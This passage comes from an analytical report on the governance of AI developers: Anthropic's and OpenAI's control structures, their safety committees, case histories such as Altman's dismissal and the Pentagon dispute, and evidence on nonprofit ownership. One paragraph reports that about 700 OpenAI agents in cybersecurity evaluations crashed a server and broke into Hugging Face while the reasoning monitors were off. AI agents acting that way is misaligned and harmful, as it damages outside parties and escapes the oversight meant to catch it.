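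Some of these companies can also influence Anthropic because they sell it chips and computing power, lend it money, and have contracts that set when it can draw on the loans. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. A six-month pause for safety work could cause Anthropic to lose sales and miss such a target. About $70.7 billion of its commitments, mostly for computing, fell due within a year of September 2026.

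Zinner cautions that the contracts do not show that any supplier has pressured Anthropic. The listing and the private sale brought in about $117 billion after costs, so Anthropic could probably have afforded a pause in its first year as a listed company. The pressure would grow if it spent the cash and had to borrow again.

Anthropic has also put Class N stock into a charitable Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg puts the holding at 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, while Vonk puts it at 6.5% after the listing. At the offer price, 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion, but the fund has no votes and so can't influence how Anthropic builds AI. The OpenAI Foundation controls its company and has about 26% of the company's surplus.

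### OpenAI's agreements with two states

The OpenAI Foundation's power also comes from a special class of stock, which lets it choose the company's whole board. OpenAI calls this stock Class N, but it does the opposite of Anthropic's Class N. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General, the Foundation has the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The word "sole" applies only to appointments, so someone else might also be able to remove a director, but the Foundation would pick the replacement.

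The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its governance guidelines
- sell itself or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other stock that votes on directors
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that would particularly harm the Foundation's rights as holder of the Class N stock

These powers last only while the Foundation holds the Class N stock, and its board decides whether to give up that stock. Stockholders cannot vote out the Foundation's directors, who fill vacancies on the board themselves. In principle, this small group could give up control of OpenAI without anyone else's vote.

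The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or any material reduction of its Class N rights. The notice must include all the material facts, and the attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review it. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, so the attorney general would have to go to court to stop a plan that seemed to break the agreement or misuse charitable assets. The 21 days provide time to do that.

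On safety, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission. In the example of the six-month delay, they could not count the stockholders' $10 billion loss as a reason to release the system. They would have to compare the $30 billion of harm with whatever good an earlier release would do for humanity. An Anthropic director could weigh the stockholders' loss along with the harm and the good.

But the rule applies only to "safety and security issues", and someone has to decide which issues those are. It clearly covers a delay to test whether a model can help build a weapon, but not the price of a product. A decision to train a much larger model without adding safety staff could be classified either way, and the company would have good commercial reasons to call it a business decision.

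The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over releases. It can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own limits. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, Altman or a substitute decides whether it is safe to release, and the committee can then intervene. On paper, this is a stronger check than Anthropic's, whose trustees could get the same result only by persuading or replacing directors.

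Several other terms rely on the company to supervise itself. A majority of its directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties, which the company's compliance officer helps provide.

OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, but the two sides can agree to loosen it. An expert quoted by Fortune in June 2026 would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes on the grounds that its structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Anthropic's listing makes that argument somewhat harder to make, since investors bought more than $90 billion of stock in a company that had told them their votes would not count.

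### Has OpenAI kept its commitments?

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, rated the company's compliance with each of its 20 commitments.

| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation still appoints the board, and the safety committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Notice to the attorneys general, training for directors |
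| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety, resources for the Foundation, independent directors |
| Uncertain or too early to tell | 3 | The company's board committees, its first annual report on the mission |

The group found no proven breach. Its eight "presumed" ratings mostly mean that it saw no sign of a breach and had no way to check. OpenAI had not published the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, the agreement on staff and resources for the Foundation, the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, or its conflict-of-interest policy. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the committee's contract, but the public is not.

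The best evidence in OpenAI's favour comes from Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. In May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. So the committee has used its power, which is more than most oversight bodies in the industry can show. It is harder to judge how much that power constrains OpenAI without knowing which models were late and by how long, because a company might readily accept a delay of a week but resist one of six months.

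The case against OpenAI rests largely on the events of July 2026, when about 700 of its AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to one of its own evaluations and said there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and the agents later broke into Hugging Face. The monitors that OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

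Not For Private Gain argues that this casts doubt on whether OpenAI considers only the mission when making safety decisions. The attack shows that OpenAI's safety work failed badly, but it is weaker evidence of a breach, because the rule governs what directors may consider. Directors who thought only of humanity could still have overseen careless engineers. These decisions may never have reached the board, which would be a different problem, because a safety committee can't stop decisions it isn't told about. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack, but it has not disclosed what the committee knew beforehand.

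The group's complaint about resources is more convincing. The committee's members are all part-time directors, and there was no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, though it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about staff for safety research, so he may have been speaking loosely. Still, the remark is consistent with a foundation that had spent its money on grants rather than supervision.

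OpenAI's published safety rules have a similar weakness. Its Preparedness Framework commits it to stop developing any model that reaches a critical level of dangerous capability. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. This document omits that commitment and largely covers models released to the public, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the second, weaker document. OpenAI said in August that it would add safeguards and update the Preparedness Framework, which it had not revised since April 2025 despite promising to review it every year.

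One gap has narrowed since the review. The agreement required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026, and the group found that OpenAI had not yet named anyone. On September 9, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Because the agreement refers to a "current" director, a strict reader could argue that an existing member had to leave the company's board, but Christiano's appointment seems to serve the purpose at least as well.

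Most of the Foundation's directors still sit on the company's board as well. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for such people "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain found that the two newest members of both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. An attorney general could strengthen the agreement more by insisting on separate boards than by giving the same directors more duties.

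### Founder control elsewhere

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. At each company, those in control hold a majority of the votes without owning a majority of the stock.

At Meta and Alphabet, the founders' shares carry ten votes each and most other voting shares carry one. A founder with a fraction *x* of the stock then has a majority when

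10*x* > 1 − *x*

which means any stake above one-eleventh, or about 9.1%. Shares with no votes, such as Alphabet's Class C, reduce this further. If half of the stock had no votes and belonged to other people, the founder would need only about 4.5%.

Anthropic's founders don't need a minimum stake of this kind. Founders at Meta or Alphabet lose control if they sell or give away enough of their stock, because the shares normally lose their extra votes when they change hands. Lichtenberg points out that Anthropic's founders could each give away 98% of their stock and keep their say. Their power is more secure in that respect, but they elect only three of seven directors, while Zuckerberg can elect Meta's entire board.

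This kind of control has become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek disclose even less than OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published enough documents for critics to identify the ones they keep secret. Safe Superintelligence belongs to its founders, employees and private investors, and has not published the terms on which they share control. Liang Wenfeng founded and controls DeepSeek, which grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he also founded. Neither company has public stockholders who could demand its records, or a charter that publicly commits it to humanity.

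| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who outside the controlling group can enforce its duties |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's board, which chooses its own members | The attorneys general, and stockholders with at least 2% of the company |
| Anthropic | The Trust (four) and the founders (three) | Stockholders with $2 million of stock |
| Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX | Founders with most of the votes | Stockholders, but only over duties to the company and its stockholders |
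| Safe Superintelligence | Its owners, on unpublished terms | Its other investors, if their contracts allow it |
| DeepSeek | Its founder | Chinese regulators |

### When a mission-driven organisation is a private club

Much of Anthropic's structure fits the description of a private club. Its founders helped to pick the first trustees, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors. The founders' own group cannot keep its votes indefinitely by replacing its members with outsiders. OpenAI's Foundation also fits the description, since its board fills its own vacancies. Both organisations are also mission-driven, since each has a binding purpose.

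Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how they restrain insiders. Anthropic has two groups that partly check each other. The founders cannot elect a majority of the board, the trustees cannot elect all of it, and the founders apparently need the employees' help to overrule the trustees. But nobody outside Anthropic has the power to enforce its duty for the public's sake alone. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board controls everything, and nobody else inside the company has an independent vote against it, but a public official is entitled to information and can sue.

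The case for keeping investors out is that they would mostly push for profit. Anthropic's founders wrote in a letter to investors, which Vonk summarises, that the company might move more slowly for the sake of safety, even if it lost business as a result. As an example, they cited a model whose wide release they postponed because it was too good at hacking. They also promised to keep advertising out of Claude. The directors of an ordinary listed company might have postponed the release too, but they would have had to worry about angry stockholders voting them out at the next election.

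The founders would bear little of the cost of a delay. If it cost Anthropic's stockholders $10 billion, the seven founders would together lose about $1 billion now, or about $200 million once they had given away 80% of their stock. In the cheating model, giving away stock reduces the money they can gain by cutting corners, and the Class F share prevents anyone with more to gain from taking over.

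Newspapers offer a precedent. The family that controls the New York Times has long elected most of its board, and defenders say this protects the paper's journalism from short-term investors. Founder control need not hurt investors. Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of very promising companies can insist on extra votes, so the votes may have had little to do with the returns. The figures also don't measure whether founder control serves the public's interest.

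The argument against this structure is that it protects bad decisions as well as good ones. If Anthropic's founders rushed out a dangerous model to beat OpenAI to AGI, stockholders could not vote them out. Vonk writes that Anthropic has switched off stockholder oversight "on purpose", which leaves governments to do the job. Frazier calls selecting five trustees to oversee such important decisions "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Frazier adds that the founders' involvement in choosing the first trustees might preserve the mission or might make the trustees less independent.

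Both sides can agree that stockholders represent humanity poorly, but they disagree about whether poor oversight is better than none. Stockholders sometimes remove dishonest or incompetent leaders, which can help the public even if the stockholders care only about their money. They can also punish leaders for being cautious. For an AGI developer, the pressure to go faster is probably the larger danger, so the case for limiting investors' votes seems sound, though it does not justify giving the power to people who answer to nobody else.

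Secrecy is much harder to defend than control, because the companies could disclose more without giving investors any more votes. Anthropic could publish every agreement that limits the Trust, and OpenAI could publish the safety committee's contract and the reasons for its two delays. Some details might have to stay private for security, but there is no such reason to hide the size of the majority needed to abolish a trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

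## What happened when mission and money conflicted: case histories

Six episodes since 2014 offer some evidence, which filed documents cannot, about whether anyone will use these powers when large sums are at stake. In each, a developer or its founders had made a commitment that somebody powerful later found inconvenient.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

Before DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google's summary of a profile in The Economist's magazine 1843. The founders did not want Google alone to control any AGI they might build. The agreement stopped Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI, "whenever it may be created".

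The founders then negotiated for years for a separate legal structure inside Google's corporate group. One idea was to use a legal structure common among nonprofits, on the grounds that no single company should control such powerful AI. But DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year and relied on Google for both money and computing power. Google also owned all of DeepMind, so it could refuse, and it did. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021, according to The Verge, that the talks had ended and that a board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. DeepMind replied that it had explored various structures over the years and still had operational autonomy.

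The failure mattered more once Google changed its mind about military work. In 2018, after staff protested against a defence contract, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google kept the deal despite opposition from staff. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter against it. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over it, and a group of London staff began campaigning for a union.

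DeepMind has since become less separate from Google. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, and that the unit's new head reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

An owner can withdraw a subsidiary's independence at any time unless it has signed away its control. But an independent DeepMind might still have made a deal with the Pentagon, since OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, signed a similar one. An independent DeepMind would also have needed billions of dollars from another investor, who would probably have wanted the same things in return as OpenAI's investors did.

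### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI faced the same need for money but began with much stronger formal protection for its mission. When it created its capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, it left the nonprofit's board in charge and gave investors no vote. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

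The pressure came from the cost of computing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, testified that the founders realised in 2017 that they would "need a big computer". According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023 in return for a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, the right to place 20 of its own employees at OpenAI, and a say in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the models.

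Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also worried about the cost. In a 2022 email quoted in WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he complained that Microsoft would lose $4 billion on the partnership the next year. He wrote that it made no sense to spend so much and "not have control of destiny". In early 2023, he told Altman that "sooner is best" for charging ChatGPT users a subscription.

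On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman by four votes to none, mainly over concerns about his honesty. Sutskever had spent months collecting evidence and had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, a serious problem for a part-time board that got most of its information from him. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

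The board's decision lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Nadella testified that within 24 hours Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary to employ them, The American Bazaar reports. He told the court that he wanted "to hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Sutskever then cast what he called "a Hail Mary" vote for Altman's return because he feared that the crisis would destroy OpenAI.

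Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible new directors. WIRED reports that they vetoed at least two and that one of the others later joined, although Nadella described their input as suggestions. Microsoft had no right to appoint anyone, but it now had some influence over who would supervise Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

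OpenAI's board had complete legal authority but failed to remove Sam Altman, a chief executive it no longer trusted. This is strong evidence that legal authority did not give the board control, but weaker evidence that money overrode the mission. The directors had not accused Altman of releasing a dangerous model for profit, and a law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that his conduct did not require his removal. The employees' motives were also mixed. Many presumably liked Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, and the board never clearly explained its decision to them. But they were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed if Altman had stayed away.

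The trial revealed how much money some insiders had at stake. Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds shares worth about $30 billion, and Sutskever's are worth about $7 billion. The nonprofit could not pay them its profits, but its subsidiary could give them stock. The subsidiary therefore restored most of the temptation that, in the cheating model, the nonprofit form was supposed to remove.

### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

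In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit would no longer control the business. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock, and the nonprofit would receive shares to fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. This would have ended the arrangement that OpenAI had described since 2019 as the main safeguard for its mission.

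OpenAI justified the change by saying that it needed far more capital than donors could supply and that investors wanted ordinary stock. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman later made a similar argument at the trial, testifying that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to build safe and powerful AI. Investors had also put in money that would become debt if OpenAI failed to restructure.

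Opponents replied that control was the nonprofit's most valuable asset and that no amount of stock could replace it. If the company wanted to release a dangerous model, a charity with $100 billion and no control could pay for hospitals, but it could not stop the release. Not For Private Gain made this argument to the two attorneys general in April 2025, in a letter whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates. Twelve former employees also filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit.

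Musk opposed the plan in a different way, by leading a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. The board turned the offer down, but the bid made it harder for OpenAI to buy out the nonprofit cheaply, because any lower price would have looked unfair to it.

The nonprofit's directors had the formal power to approve the plan, and most of them also had responsibilities to the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could go to court to protect the charity. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Taylor attributed the change to discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. OpenAI restructured in October, after further concessions.

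The nonprofit kept control of the board and received stock. People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown* values Microsoft's 27% at about $135 billion, so the nonprofit's 26% was worth about $130 billion, a third more than Musk's group had offered. Investors got rid of the cap on their returns. Microsoft also gained rights to technology that OpenAI develops after it reaches AGI. The original agreements had excluded that technology, which was one of the clearest ways OpenAI put its mission ahead of its partner's interests.

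David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, thought the nonprofit had given away too much in 2023 and again in 2025 without properly valuing what it got in return. One of OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more. This exchange was about money, which was not the opponents' main concern.

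The episode shows that outside officials can stop a developer from abandoning a commitment even when its directors and investors both want to. Why this happened is less clear, because the attorneys general negotiated in private while Musk, the former employees and the campaigners were all applying pressure. The attorneys general may have needed the publicity to act as firmly as they did, or they might have insisted on nonprofit control without it.

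### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit could have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. He gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left the board in 2018. He sued in federal court in August 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted Altman off the board, the for-profit structure undone and about $150 billion paid to the charity.

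Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo also confronted Brockman with a journal entry from OpenAI's early days in which Brockman had described launching a for-profit without Musk as "morally bankrupt". Molo alleged that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely said that none was needed. Schizer, an expert witness who could only assume that the allegation was true, testified that a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

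OpenAI answered that nobody had promised Musk it would remain a nonprofit forever. Sutskever, who had little loyalty to Altman by then, said he knew of no such promise. The defence also argued that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit, so long as he controlled it. Sutskever testified that Musk had demanded control and a majority of the economic interest, and Altman described an early proposal to merge OpenAI with Musk's car company, Tesla. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor of Musk's own AI company, xAI.

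The jury never decided between these accounts because it found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, so his claims were too late if the breach happened before August 2021 and he knew or should have known about it by then. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously agreed with OpenAI. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

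Molo said he planned to appeal and stressed that there was no finding on the breach itself. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict substantive because it meant that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Savitt may be right about Musk's motives, but the verdict established only that Musk sued too late, which leaves open whether OpenAI kept to its charitable purpose. An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes the judge as finding "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's conclusion.

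The case also shows one reason it is hard to enforce a mission through private lawsuits. OpenAI changed in small steps over about a decade, from donations to a capped-profit subsidiary to investment by Microsoft to ordinary stock. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had trouble proving harm, since the nonprofit was still in charge and the profit caps were still in place, but one who waited until the harm was obvious risked missing the deadline to sue.

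Musk was an awkward person to defend OpenAI's mission, since he owned a competitor and had sought control of OpenAI himself. But few others who might have brought a similar case could have paid for a three-week trial, which makes the attorneys general even more important.

### xAI's brief life as a benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. xAI had given up that status by May 2024, about three months before Musk filed the federal suit against OpenAI.

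Musk controlled xAI, so no trustee, foundation or public official stood in the way of the change. Nobody outside the company seems to have noticed it until journalists obtained the state's records in August 2025. xAI never publicly explained its decision. It was raising billions of dollars at around the time, and investors may have preferred an ordinary company, but a lawyer could equally have been trying to simplify the paperwork.

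Too little is known about the pressure on xAI to conclude that it gave up its mission for money. It is also impossible to tell whether xAI would have behaved differently as a benefit corporation, since that status would have required very little of its directors. The case does show that a controlling owner can adopt a public purpose and drop it about a year later with almost no difficulty. OpenAI's much larger retreat required negotiations with two states and more than a year of public argument.

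### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Anthropic gave up the most visible business to keep a stated limit. It signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. According to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

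In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let it remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. On March 6, it ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

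Anthropic's directors could decide what the company would sell, but the department was free to buy from other suppliers. OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all signed agreements with it for classified use.

The government said it needed the models for every lawful purpose. Laws passed by an elected Congress already restrict what the military may do, and in the government's view a private supplier should not add its own restrictions. Because a company can retrain a model after selling it, the department also worried that a model might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this concern, writing that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work that the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

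Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled one designation illegal, finding that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other by two votes to one. The rulings do not directly contradict each other, because the second rests on a separate legal basis (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Still, one valid designation was enough to keep Claude out of military work.

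On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said it had not received the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote in late November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

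So far, Anthropic has kept its limits and lost the customer. The contract was small for a company that raised more than $90 billion from its listing nine months later, but Anthropic was risking more than the contract. In February, Amodei could not have known how many contractors would stop using Claude, or whether the dispute would frighten off investors. By refusing, Anthropic sacrificed expected income, and none of its main competitors did the same.

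It is harder to credit Anthropic's legal form for the refusal. The limits were in its contracts, not its charter, and there is no sign that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to intervene. The directors of an ordinary company could probably have refused too, by arguing that autonomous weapons would damage its reputation and drive away staff. The refusal may even have made up for some of the losses it caused by attracting customers and researchers who admired it.

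The dispute also raises the question of who should set such limits. People who fear autonomous weapons will be glad that Anthropic's leaders held firm, but those who trust elected governments more than technology executives may see a small private group overruling the public's representatives. The surveillance limit also protects only Americans. That part of the contract contains no equivalent promise for the other 96% of humanity, whom Anthropic's charter also names as beneficiaries.

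### Conflicts that leave no record

These episodes are a poor sample of how often developers keep their commitments. Suppose a company faces 100 conflicts between its mission and its profits. Its managers quietly choose the mission in 90 and profit in eight. The other two become public fights, and both end in favor of profit. Outsiders would see a company that always gives in, although it keeps its word nine times out of ten. Conversely, a company that quietly gave in 99 times and publicly refused once could be known only for the refusal.

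At least three of the known conflicts could easily have stayed hidden. DeepMind's negotiations became public because somebody talked to a reporter. xAI's change of status went unnoticed for more than a year. OpenAI's safety committee had twice asked for a model to be delayed, which the public learned only because the committee's chair testified in Musk's lawsuit.

It is hard to guess whether the bias in these cases makes companies look better or worse than they are. Companies have good reason to announce their sacrifices and keep quiet about the promises they drop, while disgruntled employees and competitors have the opposite incentive. The most effective safeguards may also leave the least evidence. If executives expect the board to block a reckless release, they will not propose it, and outsiders will never see the board block anything.

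The cases are not independent of each other. Three of the six concern OpenAI, and Musk played a part in most of them. Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from a trial in which both sides chose what to show the jury. A pattern that seems to hold across all six may only describe how a few unusual people in California behave.

### Why formal powers fail

Even this small sample is enough to examine two explanations of what went wrong in November 2023. One is that a board's formal powers fail whenever staff and investors can leave, because the board has nothing left to control if they go. The other is that those powers fail only when they are badly designed.

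The threat of departure can be put in numbers. Suppose OpenAI was worth 60 to its mission under a chief executive whom the board distrusted, and would be worth 100 under a better one if everybody stayed. If only a share *s* of its capability survived the dismissal, the board should have gone ahead only if

100 × *s* > 60

or in other words if more than 60% survived. The threshold is higher if the people who leave go on to build AGI somewhere with less concern for safety. If each unit of capability that left did half a unit of harm to the mission, at least 73% would have to stay. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff were threatening to go, so on these numbers the directors were right to give in, even if they had also been right to dismiss Altman.

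Supporters of the design explanation would ask why so many people were ready to leave. Sutskever criticised the other directors for rushing, for lacking experience and for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good". Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a clear account of the reasons. A better-prepared board might have lined up a permanent successor, shown the staff its evidence and talked to Microsoft first. OpenAI could also have written its contracts so that Microsoft would lose its licence for hiring a large part of OpenAI's staff. If these steps had let OpenAI keep three-quarters of the capability, the dismissal would have been worthwhile.

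The other conflicts that had an identifiable outcome help to separate the two explanations.

| Conflict | Who held the formal power | Who could leave | Did the formal power hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's independence | Google, as owner | The founders and staff | Yes, for Google |
| Altman's dismissal | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Nearly all the staff, with Microsoft ready to hire them | No |
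| OpenAI's restructuring | The nonprofit's board, with two attorneys general supervising | Investors, who could turn their money into debt | Largely |
| xAI's change of status | Musk | Nobody needed to | Yes, for Musk |
| Anthropic and the Defense Department | Anthropic's board | The department, as a customer | Yes |

Formal power can hold even when employees are free to leave. Google's engineers are among the most employable people in the world, and many left for competitors in 2026, but Google kept its Pentagon contract. The employees Nolan interviewed mostly blamed the departures on better offers and frustration at falling behind. People who leave one at a time for different reasons are much less of a threat than 700 who sign the same letter. Google also owned the computers, the money and the models, while OpenAI's board needed Microsoft for most of these.

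xAI points towards design. Its public purpose had no protector except the man who controlled the company, so it was gone as soon as he stopped wanting it. The restructuring points the same way. An attorney general does not depend on OpenAI's staff or money, and charitable assets cannot resign and move to Microsoft. Departure threats had much less force against these officials than against a part-time board of six.

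But the design explanation is too easy to defend. After any failure, a critic can find some clause that would have prevented it and call its absence a design flaw. To be useful, the explanation has to help us identify weak structures before they fail. It also has to account for why the founders did not choose a better design, and at OpenAI the reason was partly money. A contract that made Microsoft give up its licence in a crisis would have protected the board, but Nadella's email about "control of destiny" suggests that Microsoft would not have invested $13 billion on those terms.

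The most plausible account therefore combines the two. The ability to leave limits what a board can do, design affects how tight that limit is, and investors bargain over the design before they invest. A developer that needs outside capital will usually have to give investors some way to protect themselves if the board acts against them. It can still keep a safeguard that does not depend on investors' goodwill, as OpenAI did with supervision by two states.

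Anthropic has not yet faced a crisis like this. The directors the Trust elects could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei, but the other founders and much of the staff might leave with him, and Amazon and Google would be well placed to hire them. The Trust would then face the same calculation as OpenAI's board did, but with no attorney general responsible for defending the public's interest in the company.

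## Does legal form predict conduct? Comparisons across organisations

Six disputes are too few to show whether mission-driven organisations usually behave better than ordinary companies. Researchers have made similar comparisons on a much larger scale among hospitals, nursing homes and foundation-owned European companies. If the theory of contract failure is right, nonprofits should do better in such studies, especially where customers can't easily judge quality.

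### Nursing homes, hospitals and dialysis

Some of the best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine many studies into one estimate. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* reports the results of a 2009 meta-analysis on nursing homes by Comondore and colleagues, who reviewed 82 studies. *Does Ownership Matter?* reports the results of three meta-analyses by Devereaux and colleagues on deaths in US hospitals (14 studies), deaths among dialysis patients (eight studies) and the cost of hospital care.

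| Setting | Outcome | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Amount or quality of staffing | 11% higher at nonprofits | 7% to 14% higher |
| Nursing homes | Pressure ulcers | 9% lower at nonprofits | 2% to 17% lower |
| Nursing homes | Faults found by government inspectors | 10% lower at nonprofits | 22% lower to 4% higher |
| Nursing homes | Use of physical restraints | 7% lower at nonprofits | 18% lower to 5% higher |
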